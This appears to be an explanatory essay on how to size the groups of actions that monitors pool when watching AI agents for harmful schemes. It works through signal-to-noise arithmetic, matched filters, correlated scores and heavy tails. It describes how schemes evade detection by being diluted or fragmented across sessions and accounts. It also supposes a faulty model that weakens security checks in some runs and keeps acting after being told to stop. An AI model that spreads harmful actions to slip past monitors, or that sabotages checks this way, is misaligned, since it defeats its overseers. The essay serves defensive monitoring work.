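# Choosing the size of the group when monitoring AI agents for harmful schemes

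## What is an aggregation unit, and what is the footprint of a scheme?

Companies that provide AI agents monitor them for harmful activity, much as banks monitor card payments for fraud. Software scores each action for suspicion, and a person or more expensive software investigates the actions with high scores. A single action is often too ambiguous for this to work. For example, listing the files on a server can be part of a break-in or of ordinary maintenance. Companies can therefore combine the scores for a group of actions, such as everything one customer did in a month, and judge the group as a whole. How large the group should be depends on how large the harmful scheme is and where its parts are, which the company usually doesn't know.

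### Agents, logs and scores

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the agent as planning a step, acting through its available tools, observing the outcome and repeating the cycle. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into real operations such as running a command or sending an email. One operator can run many instances of the same agent at once, each with its own context, which is the text the model has to work from.

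Each turn of the loop can leave a record. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a log format for sessions, where a session is one agent run or one conversation. Their log holds a session identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a time-stamped list of events: prompts, the model's reasoning, tool calls with their arguments, and replies. A draft open standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, has similar identifiers for the conversation, the agent and the model, but it leaves out the text of the messages unless the operator opts in. From the default fields alone, a monitor could tell which agent ran and on which model, but not what anyone wrote. Below, an "action" means one logged event, such as a prompt, a tool call or a reply.

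The monitor is often a language model too. It reads the agent's activity and returns a suspicion score. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, the instructions define 0 as certainty that the agent did nothing suspicious, 50 as complete uncertainty, and 100 as certainty that it did something unacceptable. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) scores each incoming request, with its context so far, between 0 and 1.

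Benign actions get different scores. A security engineer testing the company's own network looks odder than someone tidying a spreadsheet, and the monitor is erratic. This scatter is the random variation. We measure it with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average score. To make the different scales comparable, we can shift and stretch them so that benign actions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. All suspicion scores from here on use that scale. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about one benign action in 6 scores above 1 and about one in 44 scores above 2.

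Harmful actions score higher on average than benign ones. The per-action signal, δ, is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A δ of 0.5 is a weak signal. If scores are normally distributed, a harmful action would then outscore a randomly chosen benign one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### The groups a monitor can pool

An aggregation unit is the group of actions whose scores a monitor pools into one verdict. Six units recur in practice.

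| Unit | What it contains | Who can see all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One prompt, tool call or reply | Whoever runs the monitor, at the moment it happens |
| Session | One agent run or conversation | The business running the agent; the model's provider, if it retains data |
| Account | All sessions of one end user | The business whose product the user logs in to; the provider, if that business labels its users |
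| Organization | All accounts under one customer of the provider | The customer; a provider, for the traffic that passes through it |
| Linked cluster | Sessions or accounts that a defender joins on evidence | A provider with many customers, within its own platform |
| Model version | Every copy of one model, wherever it runs | Often no one |

In principle, actions belong to sessions, sessions to accounts, and accounts to organizations, but in practice this nesting has gaps. An agent can start other agents, each in its own session, and the connection is lost unless someone records it. Kainan and Hershman include an optional field for the parent session. When the agents belong to different companies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent.

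An account also does not always correspond to one person. OpenAI sells much of its service to businesses whose own customers are the end users, and it can tell those users apart only if the business attaches a label to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require such a label, which is a scrambled form of the username or email address. For visitors who have not logged in, the business can send a session identifier instead, in which case the "account" covers only one session. Intermediaries have to pass the labels on, as the hosting company Vercel does for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The choice of unit also affects enforcement. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, the whole organization can lose access to a model unless it labels its users, in which case only the user responsible can lose access. Even with labels,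 one person can open several accounts, and OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from opening new ones.

Linked clusters are meant to identify the person or group behind several accounts. They are built using linking signals, which are evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong together. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, pool by user ID and suggest payment instruments, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and IP addresses as identifiers that are harder for an attacker to multiply. Brown and colleagues link by content. Their system converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups it with the most similar earlier requests, whoever sent them. A cluster built this way can include a few sessions from one organization and a few from another, so it doesn't fit within either.

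Model version does not fit into a hierarchy with the other units in the table, because one session may call several models, and thousands of unrelated organizations may call the same one. A requested model name also may not correspond to one stable underlying model, so *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported.

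A defender can pool only the records it holds, and contracts limit what it can keep. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers for up to 30 days for abuse monitoring. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores none of their prompts or responses after answering. For these customers, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems evaluate each interaction by itself. An agent's later requests usually include the earlier conversation, so evaluating one request can also cover earlier steps, but the provider can't pool records across accounts. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Even so, a 30-day window can't contain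 all of a scheme that runs for three months.

Both companies are moving the data into storage that the customer controls. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system in which software looks across related interactions and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which alerts go to the customer's security team.

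Cloud platforms that resell models further limit how much traffic any one company can see. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs on its Azure service are not available to OpenAI or the other model developers, and it keeps the store for human review separate for each customer's resource. The European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* likewise keeps retained traffic away from the developers. AWS retains all traffic by default for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it retains only what a classifier has flagged. If every action in a scheme is mild enough to escape the classifier, the second policy leaves no content to pool. Because the traffic of a single model version lies in separate stores under separate companies, a count over all its copies would need those companies to cooperate.

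### A hundred actions in one account, then in ten

The footprint of a scheme is the set of actions that belong to it, wherever they occur. Its size, K, is the number of those actions.

Suppose a company has 50 accounts and each performs 1,000 agent actions a month. A thief steals one employee's login and has the agent copy out customer records a little at a time, while the employee keeps working as usual. Of the account's 1,000 actions, 100 are part of the theft, so K is 100. Each of those 100 is mildly suspicious, with a δ of 0.5, so the account's average score rises from 0 to 0.05. If the monitor instead averages over all 50,000 of the company's actions, the same 100 actions raise the average by only 0.001.

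The loss in the larger pool is called dilution. The unit is larger than the scheme, so the verdict is based on benign actions as well as harmful ones. The fiftyfold drop overstates the damage, because the average of a large group also varies less by chance than the average of a small one. The next section calculates the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the rise divided by the size of this chance variation.

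If the thief instead steals ten logins and does 10 of the 100 actions from each, no single account's average rises by more than 0.005, a tenth of the earlier rise. This is fragmentation, where a scheme is spread across several units and each unit holds only part of it. The company-wide average still rises by 0.001, because it includes the same 100 actions. If the defender finds out that the ten accounts belong together and pools them, the average over their 10,000 actions also rises by 0.005, but chance moves this average less because it covers ten times as many actions. Linking the accounts therefore recovers part of the lost detectability, though the pool still has 99 benign actions for every harmful one.

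Whether a scheme is diluted or fragmented depends on the monitor's aggregation unit. If the original theft, in one account, was spread over twenty sessions, it is diluted for a monitor that pools over the whole company and fragmented for a monitor that judges one session at a time.

### Thresholds and mistakes

A monitor raises an alarm when a unit's score reaches a set threshold. Some benign units will reach any threshold by chance, and the share that do is the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful units, or of schemes, that the monitor catches. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall.

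In Isak and Dressman's test on 336 scenarios, a detector that judged every session separately had a precision of 96.2% but a recall of 44.6%, which means its alarms were nearly always right but it missed more than half of the attacks. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the detector's false-positive rate was about 1.8%. At that rate, in a population where one user in 1,000 is an attacker, its precision would fall to about 2.5%, or about 39 false alarms for every real one.

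It also helps to check what a rate counts. Brown and colleagues count an attack as caught when their monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but their false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations with a refusal. The first rate is per scheme and the second is per conversation, so neither can substitute for a rate per account.

Smaller units are more numerous, and testing more units requires a higher threshold to keep the number of false alarms the same. Suppose the security team in the invented company has a false-alarm budget of about one a month. If it tests 50 accounts, each benign account can have a 1-in-50 chance of a false alarm, which under a bell curve puts the threshold about 2.1 standard deviations above the average for an account. If it tests all 50,000 actions singly, each can have only a 1-in-50,000 chance, and the threshold rises to about 4.1 standard deviations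 above the average for an action. If harmful actions average 0.5 standard deviations above benign ones and their scores scatter as widely, each has roughly a 1-in-6,500 chance of crossing that threshold. The monitor would then miss all 100 actions of the theft more than 98% of the time.

### Schemes by people and schemes by models

The thief in the example misuses an agent that follows instructions. In a second kind of scheme, the model itself behaves harmfully without anyone misusing it, and the behavior recurs wherever copies of the model run. AI companies say they watch for both kinds. OpenAI's post on data retention mentions bad actors who coordinate across accounts and a system that continues to act after a user has told it to stop. Anthropic writes of misuse and "autonomous misbehavior".

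A person's scheme and a model's scheme leave different footprints. A person's scheme extends across the accounts that person controls, which may share a payment card or an address. A model's scheme can extend to wherever the model is used. If a coding model weakens a security check in one of every thousand runs, the harmful actions are scattered across all the organizations that use it, with a few in each. These cases share a model version, but payment records and IP addresses will not connect them because the customers are unrelated. Reid and colleagues point out that many instances from one specification can carry the same flaw and so fail in the same way at scale, which a workforce of independently minded employees would not do. "Scheme" covers this case too, whether or not the model has anything that could be called a plan.

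A pool the size of one account might suit a defender looking for the thief with one stolen login, but it would contain almost none of the faulty model's footprint. How large should the defender make the pool if they have to choose before knowing which of the two schemes is under way?

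## Why is detection strongest when the unit and the scheme coincide?

If a defender knew which actions belonged to a scheme, it would be best to pool exactly those actions, because a smaller pool leaves out evidence and a larger one adds noise. A pool that is too small by some factor, such as ten, lowers the signal-to-noise ratio as much as one that is too large by the same factor.

### Signal and noise in one pool

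We model each suspicion score as the sum of two parts: a signal, which is δ if the action is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and random noise. The noise averages 0, has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1, and is independent from one action to the next. Independence is a strong assumption because one customer's scores tend to rise and fall together, and the results below are weaker without it.

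Take a unit of m actions, of which a fraction f is harmful, and add up the scores. There are f·m harmful actions and each contributes δ on average, so the total rises by f·m·δ. The noise grows more slowly, because high and low errors partly cancel. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a variance of m and a standard deviation of √m. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

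f·m·δ ÷ √m = f·√m·δ

An average has the same ratio as a total, because dividing by m shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. A ratio of 3 means that the scheme raises its unit's score three standard deviations above the score of a typical benign unit.

For the thief with one stolen login, who made 100 of the account's 1,000 actions, the ratio is 0.1 × √1,000 × 0.5, or about 1.6. For all 50,000 of the company's actions, it is about 0.22, a sevenfold drop, compared with a fiftyfold drop in the average score. If the thief spreads the theft over ten logins, each account has a ratio of about 0.16. Linking the ten accounts raises the ratio to 0.5, which is higher than the ratio for any one of them or for the whole company, but less than a third of the 1.6 when the thief used only one account.

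The faulty coding model is different because its harmful actions are scattered evenly. If one action in 1,000 is harmful wherever the model runs, f stays at 0.001 however far the defender extends the pool, and the ratio keeps growing with √m. With δ at 0.5, the 50,000 actions of one organization give a ratio of only 0.11, and a ratio of 5 would take 100 million actions. Unless the defender can tell which runs are faulty, the best pool for this scheme is every copy of the model.

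### Too small by a factor of ten, or too large

For a scheme of K actions, the ratio rises as the unit grows until the two coincide, then falls. While the unit lies inside the scheme, all its actions are harmful, so f is 1 and the ratio is δ√m, which reaches δ√K when the unit coincides with the scheme. A larger unit contains the whole scheme plus some benign actions, so f is K/m and the ratio is δK/√m. The ratio falls because each extra benign action adds noise but no signal.

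If the unit is too small by a factor c, then m = K/c and the ratio is δ√(K/c). If it is too large by the same factor, then m = cK and the ratio is δK/√(cK). Both simplify to δ√K ÷ √c, so a mismatch by a factor c in either direction divides the best possible ratio by √c. The ratio falls to 71% of its best possible value when the unit is half or twice the right size, 50% when the mismatch is fourfold, 32% when it is tenfold, and 10% when it is hundredfold.

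Radio astronomers rely on the same rule. A telescope records a long series of readings that may contain a brief pulse of unknown length, and software adds up the readings in a window that slides along the series. Men and Barr (2024), in *TransientX*, give a loss that follows the same square root whether the window is too wide or too narrow. Adámek and Armour (2019), in *Single Pulse Detection Algorithms for Real-time Fast Radio Burst Searches using GPUs*, obtain the same curve, with its peak where the window is as long as the pulse.

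How closely the unit must match the scheme depends on how much loss a searcher will tolerate. Physicists who look for gravitational waves compare their data with a large set of calculated waveforms, and *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) describes spacing these so that no signal loses more than 3% of its signal-to-noise ratio. To meet that standard, a defender's unit would have to be within about 6% of the scheme's size. The units available to AI companies differ in size by much more than that. In the invented company, going from one account to the whole company makes the unit 50 times as large.

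### Units that contain only part of the scheme

A real unit often holds some of the scheme's actions, misses others and includes benign ones too. Call the number of harmful actions inside the unit the overlap. The fraction f is then the overlap divided by m, and the ratio becomes:

δ × overlap ÷ √m = δ√K × overlap ÷ √(mK)

The first factor, δ√K, is the best possible ratio. The second, overlap ÷ √(mK), is the share of it that the unit keeps.

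That share is the cosine similarity of the unit and the footprint. We can write each as a list with a 1 for every action it contains and a 0 for every other action. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the overlap. The lists have geometric lengths √m and √K, and dividing the overlap by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. Adámek and Armour's formula for a window that covers part of a pulse has this form. Owen (1995), in *Search templates for gravitational waves from inspiraling binaries*, proves the general version, in which the signal and the search pattern can have any shape.

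The cosine also equals the square root of (overlap ÷ m) × (overlap ÷ K). The first factor is the share of the unit that is harmful, which dilution lowers. The second is the share of the scheme that the unit contains, which fragmentation lowers. For one account in the ten-login theft, these shares are 1% and 10%. The square root of their product is about 0.032, so the account's ratio is about 3.2% of the best possible ratio of 5, or 0.16, as found above.

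Putting a unit in the wrong place can weaken detection more than making it the wrong size. If a scheme has 100 actions, a unit of 50 that lies wholly inside it keeps 71% of the ratio. A unit of 100 that lies half outside the scheme also contains 50 harmful actions, but it adds 50 benign ones and keeps only 50%. A monitor that starts a new total every midnight, for example, will split a theft that runs from evening to morning, even if a day's activity is the right amount to pool.

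A defender can use the same formula to decide whether to join a second account to a first. If the two are equally large, joining them multiplies the noise by √2, or about 1.41, so the ratio rises only if the second account has more than about 41% as many harmful actions as the first. Adding a small account to a large pool raises the ratio only if the account's harmful share is more than half of the pool's. Including an account can therefore help even if its harmful share is noticeably lower than the rest's, but not if that share is close to zero.

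### The matched filter

A pool counts each of its actions equally and ignores all others. A monitor could instead give every action its own weight, but a short proof shows that no weighting beats δ√K.

The scheme raises the average score of action i by sᵢ, which is δ for harmful actions and 0 for the rest, and the monitor gives that action a weight wᵢ. In the weighted total, the signal is Σwᵢsᵢ, summed over all actions, and the noise has standard deviation √(Σwᵢ²). Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies both by that number and leaves their ratio unchanged, so we can scale the weights to make Σwᵢ² equal 1. The ratio is then Σwᵢsᵢ.

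Now write S for √(Σsᵢ²) and uᵢ for sᵢ/S, so that the squares of the uᵢ also add up to 1. A sum of squares can't be negative, and therefore:

0 ≤ Σ(wᵢ − uᵢ)² = Σwᵢ² + Σuᵢ² − 2Σwᵢuᵢ = 2 − 2Σwᵢuᵢ

It follows that Σwᵢuᵢ is at most 1, so the ratio, which is S times this sum, is at most S. This bound on the sum is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) use in the same way in *Signal Detection*. The ratio equals S only if every wᵢ equals uᵢ, which means that the weights are proportional to the signal. Such weights make up a matched filter.

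When all K harmful actions have the same δ, S is δ√K. The best weights are then equal on the scheme's actions and zero everywhere else, which is the same as pooling exactly the footprint. No other unit or set of weights can give a higher ratio.

The ceiling depends only on Σsᵢ², which engineers call the energy of the signal. IEEE's *Matched filters* gives the example of a long, weak radar pulse, which is as easy to detect as a short, strong one with the same energy. Likewise, one action with a δ of 5, 100 with a δ of 0.5 and 10,000 with a δ of 0.05 all give a ratio of 5 to a defender who pools exactly the right actions. If each action is half as suspicious, it takes four times as many to make the scheme equally visible.

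Some harmful actions will be more suspicious than others, and the ideal weights would favor them. A defender who doesn't know which they are usually loses little by weighting all the harmful actions equally. If half of a scheme's actions have a δ of 0.25 and half have a δ of 0.75, equal weights keep 89% of the best ratio. Astronomers accept the same compromise. According to *A Coherent Harmonic Summing Pulsar Search Code* (2026), a flat window of the right width keeps about 94% of the ratio for a bell-shaped pulse. Men and Barr find a loss of only about 9% even for pulses with a long tail, which scattering in space has smeared over ten times their original width. A unit of twice the right size loses 29%, so the defender has more to gain from finding the right size than the exact weights.

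Engineers developed the matched filter for radar during the Second World War. A radar set sends out a pulse and must detect its echo, which may be fainter than the noise in the receiver. In 1943, Dwight North of RCA Laboratories worked out how faint an echo could be and still be detected. *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems* (North, 1963) did not appear in a journal until twenty years later. David Middleton and J. H. Van Vleck reached the same filter independently. Kay and Rangaswamy (2012), in *The ubiquitous matched filter*, trace their 1946 paper back to work that Middleton did in 1943.

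Most engineers learned of matched filters from George Turin's 1960 tutorial, "An introduction to matched filters". Turin (1983) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that "little of what I wrote about was original with me". He recalled that several groups had been working on the same problem while security rules impeded the exchange of results. The tutorial grew out of an internal report at Hughes Aircraft, one volume of which was classified.

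The proof above uses only the variance of the noise, so the noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. If it does, an alarm based on the matched filter also catches more schemes than any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Oppenheim and Verghese point out that with other kinds of noise, the matched filter still has the highest ratio, but a different test might make fewer mistakes. This could matter for AI monitors, because a score that runs from 0 to 100 and is usually near 0 doesn't follow a bell curve.

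### A scheme of 100 actions among a million

To convert a ratio into a chance of detection, suppose a provider scores one million actions in a month. One scheme accounts for 100 of them, each with a δ of 0.5. The security team accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm in a month with no scheme. It divides the million actions into units of equal size, and the scheme happens to fill exactly one unit of 100 or ten units of 10, or to fall entirely within one larger unit.

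| Actions per unit | Number of units | Signal-to-noise ratio | Alarm threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.3% |

In the row for 100 actions, the unit coincides with the scheme, so the ratio is 0.5 × √100, or 5.0. The 10,000 units share the 5% budget, which allows each a false-alarm chance of 5 in a million. The threshold is therefore 4.42 standard deviations above the average, since a score that follows a bell curve exceeds that level about that often. The tail bounds in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Matched filtering* (2018) confirm this, putting the chance between 4.98 and 5.24 in a million. The scheme moves the center of its unit's bell curve from 0 to 5.0, which is 0.58 above the threshold. The unit's score crosses the threshold unless noise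 lowers it by more than 0.58, so the chance of a crossing is 72%.

With units of 10, the scheme fills ten units, each with a ratio of 0.5 × √10, or 1.58. Each of the 100,000 units can have a false-alarm chance of only 5 in 10 million, so the threshold is 4.89. One of the scheme's units crosses the threshold only if noise adds at least the missing 3.31 standard deviations, which happens about once in 2,150 times. Across all ten units, the chance of detecting the scheme is just under 0.5%.

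At 1,000 actions the ratio is again 1.58, because 900 benign actions dilute the 100 harmful ones. That is 2.31 below the threshold of 3.89, and noise makes up the difference about 1% of the time. At 10,000 actions the ratio is 0.5, which is 2.79 below the threshold, and noise makes up the difference about 0.3% of the time. In every row except the second, the team is more likely to get a false alarm somewhere than to find the scheme.

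A tenfold mismatch cuts the ratio only to about a third, but it cuts the chance of detection from 72% to 1% or less because the tail of a bell curve falls so steeply. Even a twofold mismatch would lower the chance to about 28% with units of 50 and about 23% with units of 200. The unit also needs the right boundaries. If the scheme were split evenly between two units of 100, each would have a ratio of 2.5, and the chance that either raised an alarm would be about 5%.

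### Why lower thresholds don't favor larger units

The one advantage of larger units in the table is a lower threshold, because there are fewer units that could raise a false alarm. The threshold must exceed the highest score among all the benign units. Walther (2022), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, puts the highest of n independent benign scores close to √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the four rows of the table, this comes to 4.8, 4.3, 3.7 and 3.0. The thresholds are a little higher because the team wants a 95% chance that no benign unit will cross them.

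This advantage does not make it worthwhile here to pool more actions than the scheme contains, because the threshold falls much more slowly than the ratio. When the unit matches the scheme, increasing its size by 1% lowers the ratio by about 0.025 but the threshold by only about 0.002, so the defender loses eleven times as much as they gain.

The comparison has the same result for any scheme near the limit of detection, where the best ratio and the threshold are both about equal to some value t. Enlarging the unit by a small percentage p lowers the ratio by tp/2 and the threshold by about p/t. The ratio therefore falls by more than the threshold whenever t is more than √2, or about 1.4, and all the thresholds in the table are well above that. Making the unit smaller than the scheme doesn't help either, because the ratio falls and the threshold rises. Having several harmful units gives extra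 chances of detection, but not enough to make up for both changes.

For a scheme that occupies K consecutive actions out of N, Walther gives the limit of detection as δ√K = √(2 ln(N/K)). In large samples, a suitable test almost always finds schemes that are clearly above the limit, but no test can reliably find schemes below it, even one designed for the correct size. In the worked example, the limit is 4.3, so a scheme with a ratio of 5.0 is only just above it. If δ stayed at 0.5, schemes of fewer than about 76 actions would fall below the limit.

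In Walther's model, the harmful actions come one after another in a sequence, but the actions of an account or a linked cluster are usually interleaved with everyone else's. Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand study groups of points in a network in *Detection of an Abnormal Cluster in a Network*. For groups that don't overlap, the limit is √(2 ln G), where G is the number of groups the defender has to consider. This limit doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so a defender who can list 10,000 separate accounts faces the same limit, about 4.3, as one who divides a log into 10,000 stretches of time.

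The match matters less for schemes far from the limit. At the weak end, an alarm from pooling all million actions into one unit carries almost no information, because it is raised in 5.5% of the months that contain the scheme and 5% of the months that don't. This is true even though 5.5% is a higher detection rate than most of those in the table. At the strong end, a defender can choose the wrong unit size and still detect the scheme. If each of the 100 harmful actions had a δ of 2, units of 10, 100 or 1,000 would all detect the scheme more than 99% of the time. Only units of 10,000 would usually miss it, detecting it about 10% of the time.

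## When does the square-root rule hold, and when does it break?

The square-root rule assumes that benign scores are independent, that extreme benign scores are as rare as a bell curve implies, and that a scheme's harm is the sum of its parts. Real activity violates all three assumptions. Correlation among one customer's benign actions is usually the most damaging violation, and it makes an oversized unit much worse than an undersized one.

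### When one account's benign actions resemble each other

A security engineer's work looks slightly unusual, so a monitor gives nearly all of that account's actions slightly high scores. In a simple model, each score is the sum of a level shared by all of the account's actions and noise that is independent for each action. If the level has variance ρ across accounts and the noise has variance 1 − ρ, each score has variance 1, and any two benign scores from the same account have correlation ρ.

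In a total of m scores from one account, the level appears m times and contributes m²ρ to the variance. The noise contributes m(1 − ρ). Together they give:

m²ρ + m(1 − ρ) = m(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the scores were independent, the variance would be m. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. This factor grows with m, so a correlation too small to notice between two actions can account for most of the variance in a large group. If ρ is 0.01, the factor is about 2 for 100 actions and about 11 for 1,000.

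The signal stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by the square root of this factor. For the scheme of 100 actions with a δ of 0.5, and with each unit lying inside one account, the ratios become:

| Actions per unit | Ratio if scores are independent | Ratio if ρ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The best unit still has 100 actions, but its chance of detection drops from 72% to about 19%. Making the unit too large now hurts more than making it too small. A unit ten times too small keeps 43% of the best ratio, while one ten times too large keeps only 13%. Once m is well above 1/ρ, the noise is close to m√ρ and the ratio is close to δK/(m√ρ), so doubling an oversized unit roughly halves the ratio. A defender who can't decide between judging sessions and accounts therefore has some reason to prefer sessions.

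Correlation also limits the ratio for a single account to at most δ/√ρ, which is 5 here, even if every action in the account is harmful. If the actions were independent, 10,000 harmful ones would give a ratio of 50. Pooling averages out the noise in single actions but not the differences in level between accounts. Those levels have a standard deviation of 0.1, and an entirely harmful account is only 0.5 above a typical one.

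Pooling many accounts averages out their levels, as long as the levels are independent. With independent scores, the defender needed 100 million actions from the faulty coding model to reach a ratio of 5. If those actions come from accounts of 1,000 actions each and ρ is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.5, and the defender needs about 1.1 billion actions to reach 5. Anything that moves all scores at once, such as a change to the monitor's instructions, is a bigger problem. A correlation of one in 100 million among all the pooled actions would cut the ratio from 5.0 to 3.5, and more data could never raise it above 5. Comparing the model with another version that the same monitor scored in the same week would cancel shifts in the monitor, but not changes in what customers ask for.

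A team that ignores correlation will also set its thresholds too low. In the worked example, a team that assumed the noise was √m would get about nine false alarms a month from units of 100 actions, instead of the one every 20 months it had planned for. With units of 1,000 actions, about 120 of the 1,000 units would raise false alarms. A team can avoid this by measuring how much the totals of benign units actually vary at each size. Worsley, Marrett and colleagues ran into the same problem with brain scans in *Searching Scale Space for Activation in PET Images*. They first calculated the noise in smoothed scans from an assumed pattern of correlation. Small errors in the standard deviation cause large changes in statistical significance, and this method wasn't accurate enough, so they estimated the correlation from the scans instead.

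The correlation of 0.01 is invented, but login records suggest it is realistic. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson studied eight years of remote logins at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Legitimate users failed an average of 7 logins in every 100, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If logins failed independently, the standard deviation would be 2.55. The excess implies a correlation of about 0.018, which would lower the best ratio in the running example from 5.0 to 3.0. Javed and Paxson point out that some users fail more often than others, and that one failure changes the odds of the next. For example, a user who mistyped a password will probably get it right on the second try, unlike one who has forgotten it.

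### Comparing an account with its own past

An account's level does harm only because the defender doesn't know it, and past activity provides an estimate. Suppose the defender takes the average of the m current scores and subtracts the average of h earlier, harmless ones. The level is in both averages and cancels, which leaves a variance of:

(1 − ρ)(1/m + 1/h)

With 100 harmful actions and a history of 1,000 actions, the ratio is 4.8, close to the 5.0 of the independent case. With a history of only 100, it is about 3.5, the same as with no comparison, because the short history adds as much noise as it removes. The break-even length is (1 − ρ)/ρ, or 99 actions here. With a shorter history, subtracting the full historical average makes detection worse. Subtracting only part of the average is better. With a history of 100 actions, subtracting about half works best and gives a ratio of 4.1.

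This comparison is the matched filter for correlated noise. The earlier proof that the best weights are zero outside the scheme holds only for uncorrelated noise. If 100 of an account's 1,000 actions are suspect and ρ is 0.01, the best weights are positive for those 100 and negative and a tenth as large for the other 900. Benign actions would dilute a plain total, but here they help because they show what is normal for the account.

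Disease surveillance works this way. Neill (2006), in *Detection of Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Clusters*, describes scans that use past data to estimate how many cases to expect in each place, then search for groups of places with more cases than expected. A system built on this work received emergency department records and medication sales data from more than 20,000 stores and hospitals across the United States.

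The method fails if the scheme is already in the history. A thief who has copied records at a steady rate since before the history began raises the past and current averages equally, so subtracting one from the other removes the signal along with the usual level. Jones and Kulldorff (2012), in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, acknowledge that their own method similarly adjusts away any cluster that persists over time. A 30-day limit on data retention makes this failure more likely. New accounts also have no history to subtract, and an employee who changes jobs will look suspicious for a while.

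If an account's own history is too short or too doubtful to serve as a baseline, the defender can compare the account with similar ones. Weston, Hand and colleagues do this for card fraud in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*. They give each card account a peer group of accounts that have behaved like it, and flag the account if it later departs from the group. A change that affects everyone, such as holiday shopping, causes no alarm because the peers change too. Either kind of baseline needs upkeep. According to *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), profiles of cardholders' habits need refining while a model is being developed and are demanding to run in production.

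### When a few benign scores are extreme

The thresholds in the worked example assume that scores follow a bell curve, where a score of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million actions. Scores from a real monitor may have a much heavier tail. A single benign action that scores 50 would give its unit of 100 actions a pooled ratio of about 5, the same as 100 harmful actions with a δ of 0.5.

Javed and Paxson's login data have such a tail. Legitimate users rarely failed more than 10 times in an hour before getting in. When the researchers manually checked the few who failed more than 20 times, every case appeared to be an automated job set up with the wrong password.

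Averaging over more actions helps because the average of many scores follows a bell curve more closely than individual scores do. In *Testing and estimation for clustered signals*, Cao and Wu (2022) work out how large a sliding window must be before thresholds from a bell curve are valid for the highest average in a long series. The answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rarer, measured by θ, the highest power of the scores that still has a finite average. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the window must grow faster than the number of actions raised to the power 2/θ. With a hundred times as many actions, the window must be more than about ten times as long if θ is 4, but only about three times as long if θ is 8. Larger units therefore help when scores have heavy tails, although correlation favors smaller ones.

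A defender who wants to keep the units small can instead replace each score with its rank among all the scores and pool the ranks. The most extreme action then counts for barely more than the second most extreme. No rank is more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average rank, so the score of 50 would add only 0.17 to its unit's ratio. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) shows that even when the noise follows a bell curve, a scan of ranks needs a signal only 1.023 times as large as a scan of the raw scores. A defender also has to calibrate the rank scan only once for each size of data set, because the ranks are always the same numbers in a different order.

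Another way is to trim each unit by dropping its highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. If the noise follows a bell curve and the whole unit is harmful, dropping a tenth of the scores at each end lowers the ratio by only about 3%. But the highest scores may come from the scheme itself. If 5 blatant actions are hidden among 95 ordinary ones, trimming the top 5% can remove the evidence of the scheme, and using ranks also weakens such evidence.

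Neither method helps much with a benign account that is unusual throughout. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a security researcher whose actions average 1 standard deviation above normal. Over 100 actions, the researcher's ratio is 10, twice that of the scheme. Among 10,000 accounts, about ten will belong to such researchers, and all ten will raise alarms every month. With ranks, the ratio would still be about 9. If the team raises the threshold enough to stop these alarms, the scheme will fall far below it. Rank scans are also calibrated on the assumption that benign scores are independent, so correlation within accounts would make their thresholds too low. To handle accounts like these, the team has to compare each researcher with their own past behavior or with other researchers.

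### Which pooling rule suits which scheme

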